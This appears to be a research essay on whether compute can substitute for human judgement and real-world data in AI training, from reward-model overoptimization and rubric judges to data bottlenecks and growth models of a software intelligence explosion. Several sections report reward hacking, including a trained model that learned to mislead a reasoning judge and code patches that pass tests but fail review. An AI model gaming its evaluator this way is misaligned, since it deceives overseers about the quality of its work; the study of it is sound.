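Selecting answers with an imperfect reward model does not necessarily lower their quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every answer by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so selecting by it does no harm. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were ordinary random noise, quality would keep rising, though by less than the scores.

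The harmful errors in a reward model are those that training can exploit. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and training then produces answers far longer than any that raters saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the general problem that a reward model that fits the original answers well may be inaccurate on the new answers that training produces.

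In practice such errors are common. Some newer methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula fits them too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### Models in place of raters

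The most direct way to replace raters is to ask a language model which answer is better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models on human choices and another on choices by Google's PaLM 2, then asked people to judge the results. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human feedback. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. In another test, raters judged 88 percent of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76 percent after human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimate that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

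The process still depended on people, who wrote the rating instructions, and PaLM 2 had been trained on human text and on examples of how to follow instructions. It had probably learned what most readers want from a familiar task such as summarising a Reddit post. The tie therefore shows that compute can reuse judgements already present in a model's training data. It is weaker evidence about tasks on which people have recorded few judgements.

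Written rubrics give a model more information to learn from. A rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, and a language model, called the judge, checks the answer against each item. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of rubrics by training models on medical questions and testing them on HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

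| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 percent |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0 percent |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 percent |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9 percent |

Compute replaced the work of writing rubrics, but starting from a good answer added another 3.9 points. These scores may also overstate how well the method works, because in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments the same small model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers during training and in the evaluation.

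Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked GPT-4o mini's judgements against a panel of three leading models, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Early in training on medical tasks, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the rubric items that GPT-4o mini had newly credited. By the end, it rejected 65 percent. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

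The stronger judge exposed a different problem, this time in the rubric itself. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they compared them without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 percent penalised faults. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what it should mention, so even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly misses much of what a reader would object to.

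*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall seen in 2022, in a similar set-up. A stronger judge's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent late in the run, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. Hiding a random half of each rubric at every step raised the late average to 30.1 percent but left the peak almost unchanged. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run, which is why developers train with the weaker one. All three rubric studies come largely from Scale AI, which sells human-made training data and benefits if developers think they still need it.

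### Judges that reason first

If getting a better judge mainly takes more resources, developers can use more compute for judging. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a much larger model's scores. Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. Among those that scored immediately, larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, but every model trained against them eventually declined.

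The judges agreed more closely with the large model when they reasoned for longer. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge scored 79.9 with about 43 reasoning tokens per answer, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Judging with 982 tokens per answer took as many chips as training the model being judged.

Models trained against the reasoning judges then scored higher and higher with the large model too, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing the task. The same outputs won about 90 percent of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that uses a different judge. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it.

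Liu and colleagues had no human ratings of these outputs, but by reading over 100 examples themselves, they found a failure that two strong judges had missed. Using more compute for judging had made the judge harder to fool, but the model had still learned to fool it. Only a little human input was needed, but it was essential because someone had to read the outputs to find the failure.

### Code that passes its tests

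Software seems to need human judgement least, since tests can check the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how closely those tests match what people accept, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. It recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest).

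The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

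In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) generalises from this result, arguing that AI researchers shut inside a data centre would raise their test scores without being able to tell whether the underlying skill had improved. The study supports the claim that scores would rise better than the claim that the researchers could not tell whether the skill had improved. METR says it did not find a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work after review, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

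Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked for it, so the tests in this benchmark err mainly by being too lenient. A developer who trains against the tests alone would reward patches for passing them, and would need another way to include the maintainers' further standards in the reward. Much of that could come from style guides and old reviews, which already record human judgements.

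### Where checking is easier than doing

A common reply to worries about human feedback is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A reader can recognise a clear summary without being able to write one, and a proof that took years to find may take only an afternoon to read. If this holds widely, models can supply the training signal for models better than themselves.

Lee and colleagues' results lend it some support. When the labeller was no larger than the model being trained, people preferred the trained model to the starting model 68 percent of the time, close to the 71 percent with a larger labeller. In another test, a model improved by scoring its own answers during training. It only needed to tell which of its attempts were better, not how to write a perfect answer. Its judgements did not all have to be right, either. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, reward models kept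 improving with more comparisons even though a third of the labels were reversed, because random errors tend to cancel out. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer do not cancel out, and training steers the model towards those answers.

The reply is weakest where people disagree about success. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of patches that their own projects had accepted, so a judge trained to predict their decisions would be learning from inconsistent labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that 18 AI judges were between 56 and 85 percent accurate on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would score 50. Longer reasoning can help a judge apply a standard, but it can't resolve a disagreement about which standard is right.

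Checking is also hard when success shows only later. A patch that passes review can make the next year's changes more difficult. Reed's examples include choosing the drone design that would most help an army and advising on strategy in the card game Dominion. A model that has read plenty of Dominion advice learns to write advice that looks good, whether or not it helps players win. A developer can test that advice by playing the games out, but a judge of drone designs can only go by how good they look. A model trained on that judge's scores will get better at producing designs that look good.

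### Facts and wishes

Whether compute can replace a human judgement also depends on what the judgement is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about facts, or have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how a system should behave. Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role raters play in it.

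When a rater marks a drug dose as wrong, the rating is evidence about a fact that the developer could also get from a reference book or a trial. A model that spends more compute on research may well be more reliable than the rater. Compute can replace the rater here if the fact is already known or the model can work it out. Compute is also a good candidate for extending the designers' judgement, because the designers can write down their policy, have a judge model apply it and inspect a sample of the results.

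When a rater says that an answer is too blunt, the rating measures what people want, so there is no further fact to check it against. A model can often predict such reactions well, but only people can show whether the predictions are right, and what they want may change as they get used to what the system can do. Where raters have the authority to decide, even a perfect prediction could not replace their judgement, just as an accurate poll does not replace an election.

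More ratings do not always provide more information about what people want, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many answers in rating tasks express no stable preference. In its analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A reward model trained on such data would learn partly from how people respond to the questionnaire, and training it with more compute would make it reproduce those response patterns more faithfully.

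Comparisons take people little time to make. At a minute each, 20,000 comparisons take about 330 hours, which a hundred raters could finish in an afternoon. Even an AI developer whose models improved every week could collect new opinions about tone or usefulness for each version. But some judgements depend on how a bridge, a treatment or a business turns out a year later, and hiring more raters would not speed those up.

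## Data that only the outside world can supply

Nobody can learn how a new bridge holds up from inside a data centre. Nor can they learn there how a good nurse runs a night shift, because hardly anyone writes that down step by step. Two essays from 2026 disagree about how much this would slow AI down once AI systems have taken over AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues in the first, from May, that AI could not become broadly skilled until it had spread through the economy. Tom Davidson, answering arguments of this kind for Forethought in September, expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

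### Work that leaves no record

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they can practise and at little else, which would explain why their skills are so uneven. As evidence, he cites how companies build training environments, with one engineer spending a week fixing a single failure seen in a leading model. This claim is only partly right, because working habits learned on office tasks seem to carry over to coding, though facts about a particular field don't.

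Reed then argues that for most jobs, models have nothing to practise on. The internet holds plenty of advice about running a company or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any record of someone doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares training on text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do today would take tens of billions of hours of human labour.

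He says a more sample-efficient learner can't solve this, because getting more out of each record gains nothing when there are no records. That is true, but it shows only that someone has to collect some data. How much still depends on the learner. Descriptions of a job also help. A person who has studied the rules of the road needs fewer driving lessons, and a model that has read every published guide to negotiation already knows something about how to negotiate.

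### What a simulator leaves out

AI systems might instead build a simulated workplace and practise there. Reed doubts this would work, partly because the designers could not check a simulation of a job they don't understand. A simulated hospital ward contains only the complications its designers know about, and a model's success there doesn't show them what they missed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general case against synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep correcting its approximations.

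However, a simulator can leave out most of the world and still be useful. Flight simulators teach pilots a great deal because engineers have measured how aircraft respond to the controls. For most jobs, nobody has made the equivalent measurements, and making them requires observing or doing the actual work.

Reed's other reason concerns markets. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could not replace a market, because people reveal much of what they know and want only by buying and selling. If so, no database records what customers would pay for a product that nobody has offered, because that information doesn't exist yet. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make the plan useless within about five minutes.

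Mises was writing about planning a whole economy without market prices, but an AI company could see what existing products sell for, and buyers' past choices predict many of their future ones. Preparing a payroll hardly depends on undiscovered preferences. The argument is much more convincing for new products, negotiations and war, where other people respond to what the AI does.

AI may also change jobs as it enters them, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. When AI takes over part of a job, the work left for people changes, so recordings made beforehand become a poorer guide to it.

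### A better learner instead of more data

Davidson accepts that AI companies would at first lack data on most real-world jobs. He expects AI researchers to have designed a far more efficient way of learning by then, so that a model would need no more data on a job than a human trainee does. This efficiency might come from better training algorithms, synthetic data based on a few real examples, models that learn new skills during a long working session without changing their parameters, or an entirely new approach.

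Reed asks how researchers confined to a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Davidson suggests they could develop a method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems. They would also add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the method until it transferred well.

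He expects this to work because learning methods transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use that same ability to learn string theory.

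These examples show that a method can work far from where it began, but two of them are weak evidence of how much data it needs there. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each game and could play as often as its chips allowed. The Transformer has generally needed a large new dataset for each kind of input. People do learn new fields from little data, so they are Davidson's best example. But the human ability to learn evolved through hundreds of millions of years of real-world testing, whereas AI researchers would work mostly with digital tasks. People also designed modern jobs for other people to learn, so human success at them is less surprising.

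Some experiments come closer to Davidson's scenario. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a computer discovered a learning rule using only toy environments. Agents trained with that rule then learned to play much more complex Atari video games, though the paper describes their performance only as non-trivial.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tested a learning algorithm called Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots. With the same settings throughout, Dreamer outperformed methods built for particular kinds of task. It learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions, so it uses compute to learn more from each interaction. Larger versions needed fewer interactions to solve a task, so compute replaced some of the experience.

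Both results support Davidson, but they only show transfer between simulations. Hafner and colleagues say that moving reinforcement-learning algorithms from video games to robotics normally takes substantial effort, expertise and compute. Broad transfer was an achievement in 2025, so forecasters can't assume that every new learning method will transfer broadly.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

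Even an efficient learner needs some data on each job. Davidson's Forethought essay suggests having 1,000 people in a job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months, which would give a model about 300 years of experience. At 40 hours a week, the recordings would total roughly 700,000 hours. If an AI company paid $50 an hour, recording each job would cost $35 million. Recording a thousand jobs would cost $35 billion, slightly less than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

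Reed's guess for coding is tens of billions of hours, at least 14,000 times Davidson's estimate. They differ mainly because they have different learners in mind. Reed is describing today's methods, which Davidson agrees would need a huge amount of data. Four months of recording is enough only if the much better learner is developed first.

The recordings might also fail to teach what a model needs. Reed told the news site Transformer that they probably would fail, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. Developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first round would not work, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. If each round takes four months, three failed rounds add a year.

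Some roles have far fewer than 1,000 people to record. Davidson expects AI to learn these roles by shadowing the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, and accepts that this would be slower.

### Persuading firms to share

Firms may not allow the recording. Private data protects many of them from competitors, and AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits for the data, because a model trained on it would be valuable across the whole economy.

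A footnote to the Forethought essay shows how such a sale could fail even if everyone stood to gain. Suppose three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the third firm now controls the one scarce ingredient and makes $4 of that. The two sellers share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they made together before, so no pair wants to sell alone. If all three agree to sell for $3 each, any one of them could do better by holding out for $4. Here the AI company could prevent this by making its offer conditional on all three accepting, since a firm that refused would then still make only $1. In a real industry with hundreds of firms, a single refusal would void such an offer.

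Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a model on a firm's data and lets only that firm use the model. The firm keeps its advantage, but its data isn't pooled with other firms' data. If 20 of a firm's employees do a certain job, recording 300 years of their experience takes 15 years instead of four months. A model can therefore learn one firm's particular way of working through an exclusive deal, but it would have to learn the job itself mostly from data that others had shared.

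Davidson acknowledges that owners may want to keep running their businesses, employees may resist being replaced, and legal rules may cause delays in heavily regulated industries. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard not to follow. Public agencies and monopolies face much less of that pressure.

### Amount and delay

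Recording more people at once produces more data, but it doesn't make a slow process finish sooner. Suppose a learner needs N attempts at a task, each attempt takes time t to show whether it worked, and P attempts can run at once. Learning then takes at least

(N/P) × t

where N/P is the number of rounds, rounded up to a whole number. The table shows how long this is if 100 attempts can run at once.

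| Time until the result is known | Learner needs 10,000 attempts | Learner needs 100 attempts | Learner needs 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 100 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| One week | about 2 years | 1 week | 1 week |
| Five years | 500 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Better sample efficiency saves a lot of time at first, but no more once all the needed data can be collected in one round. Running more attempts in parallel has the same limit, and when attempts start together, none of them can use the others' results. If a drug has to go through three designs, each based on how patients responded to the last, and each trial takes five years, the trials take fifteen years in total, however many patients join.

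This limits what a model can learn from four months of recordings. A thousand accountants would close their monthly books about 4,000 times in that period. A thousand construction managers would together show every stage of a building project, but no single recording would contain both a decision and its effect three years later.

Old records can fill part of the gap because they already contain results that took years to appear. Hospitals, for example, often know what happened to patients they treated ten years ago. Human experts in slow fields also rely on past results, so a model might match them without years of new data collection. The delay matters more for surpassing human experts and for testing new methods, because old records don't include results for methods nobody has tried.

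Both sides of the debate acknowledge this kind of delay. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for the final outcome. They then need evidence that the sign predicts the outcome, and a sign that does so for existing drugs may not for a drug that works in a new way.

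### Self-driving cars

Driving offers some of the best measurements of how models learn from the physical world. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to predict how a Waymo car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The data covered 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. That is about 22,000 times the 20 hours of practice a teenager needs, but somewhat less than Davidson would collect for each job.

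The team trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters. Error fell with compute along much the same kind of curve as in language, so the Transformer carried over to driving, but the balance between model size and data did not. At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which means driving models need relatively more data and fewer parameters.

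As compute C grew, the best model size rose as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore use a model about 18 times as large and 7.6 times as many examples. Compute and driving data are complements, because more compute increases the amount of driving data a developer can use well.

Models trained with more compute also drove better in a simulator, failing fewer 30-second scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The simulator relied on real driving, because it replayed recorded traffic and included simulated road users that imitated real ones.

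Other results give less reason to expect steady gains. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that more data kept reducing the error in predicted paths, but driving did not improve indefinitely in closed-loop tests, where the model's own actions affect what happens next. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of models trained to imitate drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues also saw their curve flatten, but could not tell whether their models were close to the limit of what anyone can predict or the data was too limited.

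Ordinary driving also supplies few examples of rare events. Something that happens once in a million miles would appear about six times in Waymo's 5.6 million. To be 95 percent confident that a car causes serious accidents less than once per million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without a serious accident. At 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in the data, one car driving day and night would take 27 years, but 1,000 cars would take ten days. A large fleet can therefore collect enough data, and the delay in feedback is minor because most mistakes show up within seconds.

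Yet self-driving cars took decades to develop. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which attributes this to safety and practical limits on how quickly each version could learn. A company can't release 1,000 untested cars onto the streets, so it has to start with a few, fix what goes wrong and then expand. The P in the formula therefore stays small until the cars are good. The same would apply to surgery or running a power station, but much less to office work, where a supervisor can throw away a bad draft.

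### Robots

Robot developers also have no existing source of data equivalent to the web. They know from language models that large datasets matter, but the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls his field "science rich and data poor".

Two substitutes are first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model to train on both in pretraining, and it can control robots in basic tasks without specific training for them. This is encouraging for Davidson's plan because it shows that models can learn something about physical work from head-mounted cameras, although basic tasks are still far from a full job.

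Current robots are also unreliable. Labs improve them by having people correct their mistakes, which Vedder considers unworkable if every new task requires it. He is confident that the solution is to record a real setting, rebuild it in a conventional simulator, have the robot practise there by reinforcement learning, and then return the robot to the real world. Compute would then supply most of the practice, but the settings and the final test would still come from the outside world. Vedder calls this the field's last research agenda because researchers can't yet make it work well.

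### Learning from experience and live use

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data is nearly exhausted in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. An agent would act over months or years and carry what it learned from one task to the next. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a student's exam scores, instead of an expert's opinion of its lesson plan. Measured results can show that an idea works even if the expert doesn't appreciate it, so the agent wouldn't be limited by the expert's judgment.

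Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. That thousandfold increase required only compute. Many of their other examples, such as a health assistant that follows a person's sleep or an agent that runs laboratory experiments, depend on people and equipment, so a data centre can produce only some of what they call "experience".

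Silver and Sutton say that earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulation to reality. They expect newer agents to do so because these agents can already use computers the way people do. They also accept that some experience takes time to gather. Drug trials cannot finish overnight, they write, and this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

Investors have backed this approach heavily. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

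A product that people already use is a natural place to gather experience, but for most jobs an AI company would need its customers' permission. Reed exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work from his argument, because AI companies do this work themselves. Anthropic's engineers, for example, can see where its models fail at coding without asking another firm for data.

Live use doesn't always produce the best training data, though. Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles driven by people for their driving models, as a measure of quality, and left out the miles Waymo's cars had driven themselves.

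Measured results can mislead a model as well. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, which the system would adjust if the user was dissatisfied. But some drugs lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so a model could raise this reward without achieving the goal, just as models exploit errors in a reward model. The user's complaints would correct only the problems the user noticed.

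Live use can also supply enough data without shortening the wait for each result. Suppose a million people a day take a model's advice, and each piece takes a year to prove right or wrong. After the first year, a million results arrive every day, but they all concern advice given a year earlier. If the company releases a new model every month, those results come from a model twelve versions old, and the current one may make different mistakes.

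## What separate inputs do to models of AI self-amplification

Slow feedback from the outside world would delay AI's spread into jobs outside AI research. It would hold back a software intelligence explosion only if AI research depends on something that compute can't supply. Forecasters describe such an explosion with a short growth equation, and adding another input to it shows how scarce that input has to be before progress stops accelerating.

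### The one-quantity model

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the usual version, which adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k × E^λ / S^b

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The exponent b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better.

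Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research effort, since the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. If E rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to

S^(λ − b)

Each doubling of S takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than b, and more time if λ is smaller. Economists call the ratio r = λ/b the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total effort spent on it so far doubles.

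Epoch AI's most reliable estimate of r comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests the developers had run. The result was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably below 1 for chess engines but could be above it. In computer vision and three other fields, the median estimates were above 1, but the data were too sparse to rule out lower values. The Stockfish estimate comes from a field where data was never scarce, because a chess engine can play as many practice games as its developers want.

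In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a fuller forecast on the same equation. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and their median exponents are λ = 0.3 and b = 0.25. Each doubling then takes about 97 percent as long as the previous one. The first takes only about 11 days, so if the pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 11 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that software has a ceiling and that r falls to zero as software approaches it. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten.

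### Where the models put data

Davidson and Houlden define software as everything that improves AI apart from more compute, including algorithms, data and fine-tuning. In their model, better data therefore raises S in the same way as a better architecture. They do give research effort a second input, the compute used for experiments:

E = L^α × C^(1 − α)

L is the labour of AI researchers, which grows with S, and C is experiment compute, which stays fixed. When α is 0.5, a given rise in labour raises effort much less than it would if labour were the only input. The λ of 0.3 above already includes this effect.

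Davidson and Houlden's model has no separate term for data. They treat synthetic data as one way to raise effective compute and don't model how AI would produce it. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic, because developers may have to use a lot of compute to make high-quality data, which was not necessary before.

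Other models also have no separate term for data. By Davidson and Houlden's account, Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds hardware research, rising spending on chips and partial automation. The forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, starts from an estimate of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI on their own. That estimate can include time spent gathering data, but it doesn't show how much of that time AI could save. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI describes two kinds of model of a software intelligence explosion, one that counts only research effort and one that also counts experiment compute.

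A model that includes data in S assumes that AI researchers can keep improving data as fast as they improve everything else. Davidson and Houlden tested a different bottleneck, the time it takes to train each new model. In that variant, AI researchers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and the forecast hardly changes. A shortage of outside data is harder to relieve this way, because better software doesn't make an expert think faster or a trial finish sooner.

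### An illustration with a fixed second input

Suppose that AI research also needs an input Q that chips can't supply, such as expert judgement or records of how good researchers work. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any published forecast. Let research effort be

E = S^(1 − θ) × Q^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside input. If Q stays fixed while software improves, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ(1 − θ) − b), and progress accelerates only if

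r(1 − θ) > 1

With r at 1.2 and θ at 0.25, the product is 0.9, so progress slows. The change is small at first. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, each doubling takes 1.7 percent longer than the last, whereas in the model without the outside input each takes 3.4 percent less time. After 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, a doubling takes 41 percent longer than at the start. In the model without the outside input, it takes half as long as at the start.

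Estimates of r are so uncertain that a fixed input changes the odds of acceleration without settling whether it happens. Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r gives a 58 percent chance that it is above 1. If θ is 0.25, acceleration requires r to be above 1.33, which has a 45 percent chance under the same distribution.

This formula is lenient in one respect, because enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of Q. If the two inputs are poor substitutes, no amount of labour can. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and with S, Q and E all measured relative to their starting levels, research effort is

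E = 1 / ((1 − θ)/S + θ/Q)

As S grows, (1 − θ)/S approaches zero and E approaches Q/θ. If Q is fixed and has a weight of only 5 percent, effort can never exceed 20 times its starting level. Software keeps improving as effort nears that limit, but ever more slowly.

Acceleration ends well before effort reaches this limit. The table shows the largest weight the outside input can have if labour can replace it freely, and the software level at which acceleration ends if labour replaces it poorly.

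| Returns to research effort, r | Labour replaces Q freely: largest θ that allows acceleration | Labour replaces Q poorly, θ of 5 percent: software level where acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17 percent | 3.8 times the start |
| 1.7 | 41 percent | 13 times |
| 3.6 | 72 percent | 49 times |

Even at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for r, acceleration ends before the sixth doubling. How well the inputs replace each other therefore matters more than the weight of the scarce input. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, and call this assumption important.

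John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes something close to poor substitution in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He observes that models can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work still stalls wherever a model has poor judgement or can't check itself. He was describing current models, and some of these weaknesses keep disappearing in new ones. Better training might also remove the bottleneck, since it is one of skill, so his observation is not direct evidence of a lasting need for outside data.

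### When AI makes the missing input

Q need not stay fixed, since AI researchers could produce it themselves. Suppose that Q grows as S^φ, where φ is 0 if AI can't add to it and 1 if it grows as fast as software. If labour can replace Q freely, progress accelerates when

r(1 − θ(1 − φ)) > 1

With r at 1.2 and θ at 0.25, this requires φ above one third, so AI would have to increase Q by at least 26 percent each time software doubled. If labour is a poor substitute for Q, effort eventually depends on Q alone, and acceleration can last only if rφ is above 1. AI would then have to increase Q by at least 78 percent per doubling.

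The scarce input can therefore lag behind software without stopping the acceleration. A forecaster needs to know how fast AI could produce what AI research requires, which is a narrower question than whether it could produce data on every job in the economy.

### Davidson's case on AI research

Davidson argues in a September 2026 Forethought essay that shortages of relevant data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few examples of good research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems and designing experiments. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

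After that point, Davidson expects data to matter less. AI companies have complete access to the setting where the AI works, because it is doing their own research. If a model is bad at some research task, they can study its failures, write tests and build practice tasks for it. Human experts can help until they become obsolete, which he expects fairly deep into the explosion.

He sees no serious shortage in the quantity of data. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. The arithmetic of training supports him, because a lab that keeps its chips, model size and training time fixed can't process more tokens than before. An explosion on those chips would therefore not need a growing supply of text.

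Davidson worries more about data quality. Much of the improvement so far has come from finding the best material people have produced, or paying experts to produce more. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. He uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that can easily come from people and their work. This ceiling is above demonstrations by a skilled undergraduate but below those a future superintelligence would give.

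Above the ceiling, there is no more data to collect, so AI has to produce better data than any it has seen. It could spend a long time on each problem, train a new model to reach the improved answers quickly, then repeat the process with that model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It uses a lot of scarce compute, but Davidson thinks it would work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces some data above the human level, as recent computer-checked proofs in mathematics show.

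Davidson also worries that AI will have no body of writing from which to learn new methods. In his account, the explosion starts when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects these systems to be far faster and more numerous than people but to need much more data to learn anything new. They would have learned current methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When AI then invents something as important as the Transformer, no such material will exist, so AI may become worse than people at working with its own invention.

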